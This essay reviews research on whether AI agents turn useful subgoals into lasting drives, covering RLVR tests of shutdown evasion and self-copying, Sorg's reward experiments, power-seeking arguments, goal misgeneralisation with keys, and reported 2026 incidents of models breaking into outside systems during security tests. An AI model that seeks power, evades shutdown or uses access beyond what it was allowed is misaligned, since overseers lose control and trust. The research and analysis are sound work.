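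*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compared an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at different stages of training. The model responded to 76 scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking, copying itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each written answer showed instrumental convergence, so the study did not score the model's actions.

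| Stage of training | Answers judged to show it |
|---|---|
| After imitating worked examples | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 29 of 76 (38.2%) |
| After 200 steps of RLVR | 35 of 76 (46.1%) |
| After all of RLVR | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |

GPT-4o judged that a quarter of the answers already showed the behaviour after the imitation stage, before any RLVR, so imitation of text is a serious alternative explanation for what models say in such tests. RLVR then appeared to raise the rate slightly before lowering it well below its starting point. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% at the end.

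The peak is the least certain part of this result, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers there, compared with 88% at the end. The experimenters also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which could have removed relevant passages if training made the model's reasoning longer. Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence against the pursuit claim. Training on problems with checkable answers gives a model few chances to gain reward by acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, so it does little to reinforce either.

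In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Nobody had meant the models to have this access, and the evidence comes from their actions rather than their answers to questions about hypothetical cases. But such tests normally involve gaining access to computer systems, so the incidents are better evidence of recklessness in carrying out a task than of a search for control beyond it.

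## Whether limited computation turns useful subgoals into lasting drives

According to the sample-efficiency reply, engineers reward curiosity because their agents can't work out for themselves what is worth finding out. Someone could accept this and become more worried, because every agent anyone builds will have limits. If limited agents do better when they want the means as well as the end, then evolution, engineering or a training algorithm may give them that desire. The agents would then seek information or control even when it didn't help them achieve anything else.

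This would support the lasting-drive claim without assuming that the agent plans well. The argument depends on limited agents doing better with such drives, and good evidence from small simulated worlds supports this. It also depends on ordinary training producing the drives, which is much less certain.

### Separating the designer's reward from the agent's

Sorg, working with his supervisors Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, notes that reinforcement learning usually uses one reward both to score the agent for the designer and to guide what the agent does. He separates these uses and asks which reward, given to the agent, would lead to the highest score on the designer's reward. He calls this the optimal reward problem. Singh's group based its reward searches on a definition of the same form, with fitness in place of the designer's reward, but Sorg uses it to ask when giving the agent a reward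 different from the designer's can help at all.

His answer compares four agents. Each is the best of its kind by the designer's reward.

| | Best agent the designer can actually build | Best of all possible agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the designer's reward | A | B |
| Pursues whichever reward works best | C | D |

C does at least as well as A, because C's designer could always have kept the original reward. D does at least as well as B for the same reason, but it can't do any better. The unbounded agents in the right-hand column can choose any possible rule for turning experience into actions, so B already follows the one that scores highest by the designer's reward, and changing the reward can't improve on it.

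It may help a bounded agent, one whose limits on planning, memory, modelling or learning time keep it from behaving optimally. Sorg points out that this isn't obvious, since an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others. He nevertheless claims that C does strictly better than A in many environments, and tests this with simulations.

### Hunting worms with a short plan

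In the first test, a simulated bird lives in a 3×3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors, which join at the left and are closed at the right. A worm lies at the closed end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm and 0 for everything else.

The bird can see the whole grid, including the worm, and learns how its moves work. It is limited mainly by how many steps ahead it plans. The longest trip between worms takes six moves, eating takes a seventh step, and the reward registers on the step after that, so the bird sometimes needs to look eight steps ahead. A bird that plans five steps ahead and has just eaten can see the next worm but can't find a plan that reaches it. Every action looks equally good, so it moves at random until it happens to get close enough.

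Sorg gave the bird a second reward for doing things it hadn't done lately:

$$\phi_c = 1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after one step earns 0, after two steps 0.5, and after a hundred steps 0.99. This "inverse-recency" reward sends the bird on a tour of the corridors instead of leaving it to shuffle back and forth. Unlike a count bonus, it recovers whenever the bird leaves an action alone for a while.

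Sorg tried every planning depth from 0 to 9. At each depth he searched for the best weighting of the two rewards, then ran 200 trials of 200,000 steps and counted the worms eaten. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it acts randomly whatever its reward. Between depths 0 and 8, the extra reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning would have. At depth 8 the benefit disappeared because the bird could find the best plan from anywhere. It ate a worm about every 6.3 steps on average, and no other reward could improve on that.

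The gain at intermediate depths came from making up for the bird's limited planning, not from faster learning. Sorg scored the birds on their long-run average rate of eating, so a bird that wasted its first 1,000 steps would have lost only half a percent of a trial. The short-sighted bird soon knows its nine squares well, but it can never plan a trip to a distant worm. If an engineer phased out the extra reward, as engineers often do with curiosity bonuses, the bird would eat less. The sample-efficiency reply therefore doesn't cover this case.

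### Different limits call for different drives

In a second version of the test, there was no limit on how far ahead the bird could plan, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember where it had already looked. The table shows how many worms it ate.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Pursues only the designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Pursues the best reward found | 74.5 |
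| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The bird with only the designer's reward did far worse than random because it tended to get stuck checking the same place. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on eating. So a strong planner can still benefit from a built-in urge to explore if it is limited in other ways, such as in its memory.

But the best drive isn't always a drive for information. A third world had a dark room covering two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. A bird with only the designer's reward kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward strongly penalised situations that the bird's model predicted badly, and gave only a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the bird ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 13.8, close to the 90.3 it could get by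 following the best route around the room.

Sorg compares this penalty to anxiety, and it is nearly the opposite of the curiosity reward for prediction error, which would have drawn the bird into the dark room. The penalty also helped in another world, where a giant fan blew the bird backwards in a way its model couldn't represent. A single reward with rounded weights worked almost perfectly in both worlds. If selection gives limited agents lasting drives, we should expect some to look like curiosity and others like caution.

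Limited learning time can produce still stranger drives. Sorg built a grid world where an agent could eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry them across the grid as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly penalised eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit from it. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating the bait.

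Sorg ran an agent with the reward suited to a 25,000-step life alongside one with the reward suited to 26,000 steps. The first agent, which ate worms, led early on but fell behind once the second had learned to fish. The worm-eater still had the drive that suited a shorter life, a small example of a drive outlasting the limit that made it useful.

### Why evolution made eating pleasant

The designer's problem has a parallel in evolution, where animals are selected for leaving descendants but like food, sex and much else. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that an animal that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants. Real animals lack this understanding, so they evolved to take pleasure in the means of leaving descendants, which compensates for their mistakes.

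In their model, an animal decides whether to take an option such as eating. Let $\Delta$ be how much eating really changes its chance of surviving to reproduce, and let $\delta$ be the animal's own estimate of that change. If survival is worth 1 to the animal and eating has an added pleasure of $y$, the animal eats whenever $\delta + y$ is above zero. The best amount of pleasure satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \mid \delta = -y\right] = 0.$$

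So when the animal is undecided, eating should on average make no difference to its survival. If the animal already judges such borderline cases correctly, the best $y$ is zero.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter. The animal's chance of surviving if it eats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it judges that chance perfectly. Its chance if it doesn't eat is always one third, but its impression of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1. With no pleasure in eating, it survives 50% of the time. The best amount of pleasure is one third, which raises survival to 52.5%. An animal that knew the true one-third chance would survive 55.6% of the time with no pleasure in eating. The first animal corresponds to Sorg's A, the second to C and the third to B.

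The pleasure corrects the animal's error and doesn't reflect how valuable the act is. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. So even when evolution shapes wants to suit a limited mind, selection wouldn't favor a separate want for a means whose value the animal already understands. This counts against the view that every useful subgoal becomes a drive.

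Evolution also changes what animals want because it can't easily change what they know. A small mutation can make carrots taste better, whereas building in an understanding of vitamin A would take many changes to the brain. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes this as a division of information, in which evolution has had a long time to establish that food is good and the individual knows where the food is.

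Arbital says that natural selection gave people a separate drive for curiosity, and that some ways of developing AI might produce similar drives. But the analogy with evolution is weaker for a language model, because pretraining teaches it a lot about vitamins and about what money and computing power are good for, so it has less need of a built-in drive to make up for what it doesn't know.

### Whether training a network does the same

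Turner thinks ordinary training could produce a lasting drive for power. In his 2024 essay *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, he argues that people train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and that many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access or computing resources. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce actions that gain power, and the parts of the network behind those actions may come to steer the AI towards gaining power for itself. In a forum post under the name TurnTrout, he gives this last step only "a decent chance".

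An AI that reserves more computing time than an experiment needs may want a safety margin for its user's sake, or it may just prefer having more. If training rewards the experiment's success, it strengthens whichever motive led the AI to reserve the extra time. Turner expects such drives to show up as small excesses, like always buying a bit too much, and not necessarily as part of a plan to take over. He predicts that AI agents will be unusually easy to steer towards seeking power, and that they will seek it in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan.

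The writer Gwern replied that this sounds like ordinary instrumental convergence, since an agent that has to handle unpredictable tasks should keep some savings, much as people buy insurance they will probably never use. Gwern added that every agent must eventually stop deliberating and act, and that nobody infers a terminal goal of twitching from a muscle that contracts in response to a signal. According to a commenter's paraphrase, Turner answered that he meant the agent as a whole would want power, even without a broader plan that called for it.

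Gwern is right that either prudence or a lasting drive for power could explain most of the behaviour Turner describes. We can tell the two apart when the agent has to pay for extra power. An agent that expects spare computing time to save it \$5 in delays should pay up to \$5 for it. If it keeps paying \$8 after ample chance to learn what the spare time is worth, prudence doesn't explain why it keeps buying.

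Sorg's results give Turner only limited support. The drives in Sorg's work came from an outer search that compared inner rewards by how successful they made the agent. Evolution works similarly, but ordinary training adjusts a network's choices directly, without such a search. The network may not even have a separate part that scores outcomes. In a comment on Turner's essay, Charles Foster asks what we gain by imagining one, since something inside the agent must eventually make decisions without consulting a further evaluator.

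But Turner's argument doesn't require a separate evaluator. Reinforcement could make a network favour power in many situations without the network storing a judgement that power is good. So the objection removes most of the support that Sorg's experiments would give to the claim that networks develop lasting drives, but it leaves open whether direct reinforcement can have a similar effect. That depends on how trained agents behave when something stops being useful.

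### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened. It needed a key to open each chest, but earned nothing for the keys themselves. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it could nearly always use another key. The experimenters then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

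The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the corner of the screen. It had never been rewarded for collecting keys. This is the best evidence here that ordinary training can turn a means into something like an end.

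But the experiment doesn't show that limited computation was the cause. Sorg's drives raised the agent's score by making up for a weakness. Here, an agent that wanted keys would have scored about as well in the training mazes as one that wanted chests, so training did little to favor the second. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the difference between these goals explicit in a version of the same world. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also values keys for their own sake behaves almost as the designer wants. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys and opens the chests late. If a designer includes enough levels of the second kind in training, the agent will lose reward by taking those detours.

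A language model can show a weaker version of the same behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible grids. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it.

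In another grid with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key. The difference is small, and the model chose slightly better moves with the key present.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't always suppress this association when its instructions gave it another goal. That seems a better explanation than a drive to collect keys, since an agent with such a drive would presumably take a key more often than one run in six when doing so had no downside. But the result does show that a useful means can still influence a model that can see the whole grid and reason before it moves.

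### Better planners with the wrong goal

If drives make up for poor planning, they should become less useful as planning improves. Sorg says that reward design has less room to help when the designer can choose from a wider range of agents, and the worm-hunting bird no longer needed its extra reward once it planned 8 steps ahead. However, the planning depth an agent needs depends on the size of its world. If the corridors were ten squares long instead of three, the bird would need to look 22 steps ahead, and a planner that looked only 8 steps ahead would need help again. An AI that runs a company won't be able to foresee every consequence of its actions.

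An agent can also keep a drive it no longer needs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate, systematically wrong estimate of what is worth having. Improving its model of the world could make things worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong things more competently.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for the means ruins a perfect planner's performance. The example has three states: a waiting state, a means and an end. Suppose an agent trying to leave the waiting state takes 100 steps on average to reach the means. It can then stay there, for a true reward of −1 per step, or move on to the end, for a true reward of 20. From the end it always returns to the waiting state.

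An agent with the right goal moves on from the means each time. One round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 1, a twentieth of the reward for the end. The agent can still complete the round and collect 21 in 102 steps, but it can also stay at the means and collect 1 on every step.

| Agent | Reward it receives per step | True reward per step |
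|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with the right goal | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Perfect planner that also values the means | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Chooses at random between staying and moving | – | 0.09 |

The perfect planner with the wrong goal reaches the means and never leaves, so it does much worse than an agent that chooses at random. In this example, any reward above about 0.2 for the means has the same effect.

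Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this three-state world. They expect similar problems where an agent can return to the end only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely. Money and computing power are roughly this kind of means, since an agent can keep accumulating them without ever finishing a task.

Such a reward can also arise without limited computation. Designers often reward means to speed up training, as in reward shaping where the added bonuses don't cancel out. Other designers learn the reward from people's choices, and people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will give her more vegetables, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

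They prove that one standard method makes this mistake. If people consider the future when they compare single steps, but the method assumes that they don't, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. A planner given this reward would treat being in a promising position as the goal, rather than as a step towards something better. This could happen with language models if people rate answers partly on how well placed the model is to do something useful later. But a lasting drive produced this way depends on the designer's mistake, not on any limit of the agent.

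### Whether learned wants wear off

A learned preference may fade once it stops leading to reward, as an animal's interest in a sound fades when food no longer follows it. Singh and colleagues compare an agent's value estimates to learned rewards of this kind. A Q-learning agent that has learned to value a key will lower its estimate each time the key leads to no reward. If each failure removes a tenth of the current estimate, less than a tenth of the original is left after 22 failures. A built-in reward for keys would never fall this way, because the agent receives it every time.

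Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, compared the two kinds of agent directly. A simulated caregiver gave an agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square in a small grid, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, but the agent went on learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner had become good at reaching the square, but its performance then dropped rapidly to zero because steps were still penalized and reaching the square no longer brought a reward.

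A second agent trained a separate network to predict the caregiver's reward and used those predictions as its own reward after the caregiver left. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent reached the square less often and learned to walk in loops that gave it more of the predicted reward.

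A drive can therefore outlast its original reward if the agent has an internal source of reward that doesn't depend on the original one. The experimenters had to build in that source, and the ordinary learner didn't develop one. This is decent evidence against the idea that reinforcement alone creates drives that survive further training, though the agent was small and the task very simple.

The ordinary learner lost its habit only because it kept learning after the reward stopped. Companies usually train a language model and then deploy it with fixed weights, so a useless habit won't wear off from lack of reward between versions. The model can still identify something as useless during a task and ignore it, as GPT-OSS-20B did with the key in 83% of runs. For the other 17%, a better test would be to keep training the model in grids without doors and measure how long it keeps picking up the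 key.
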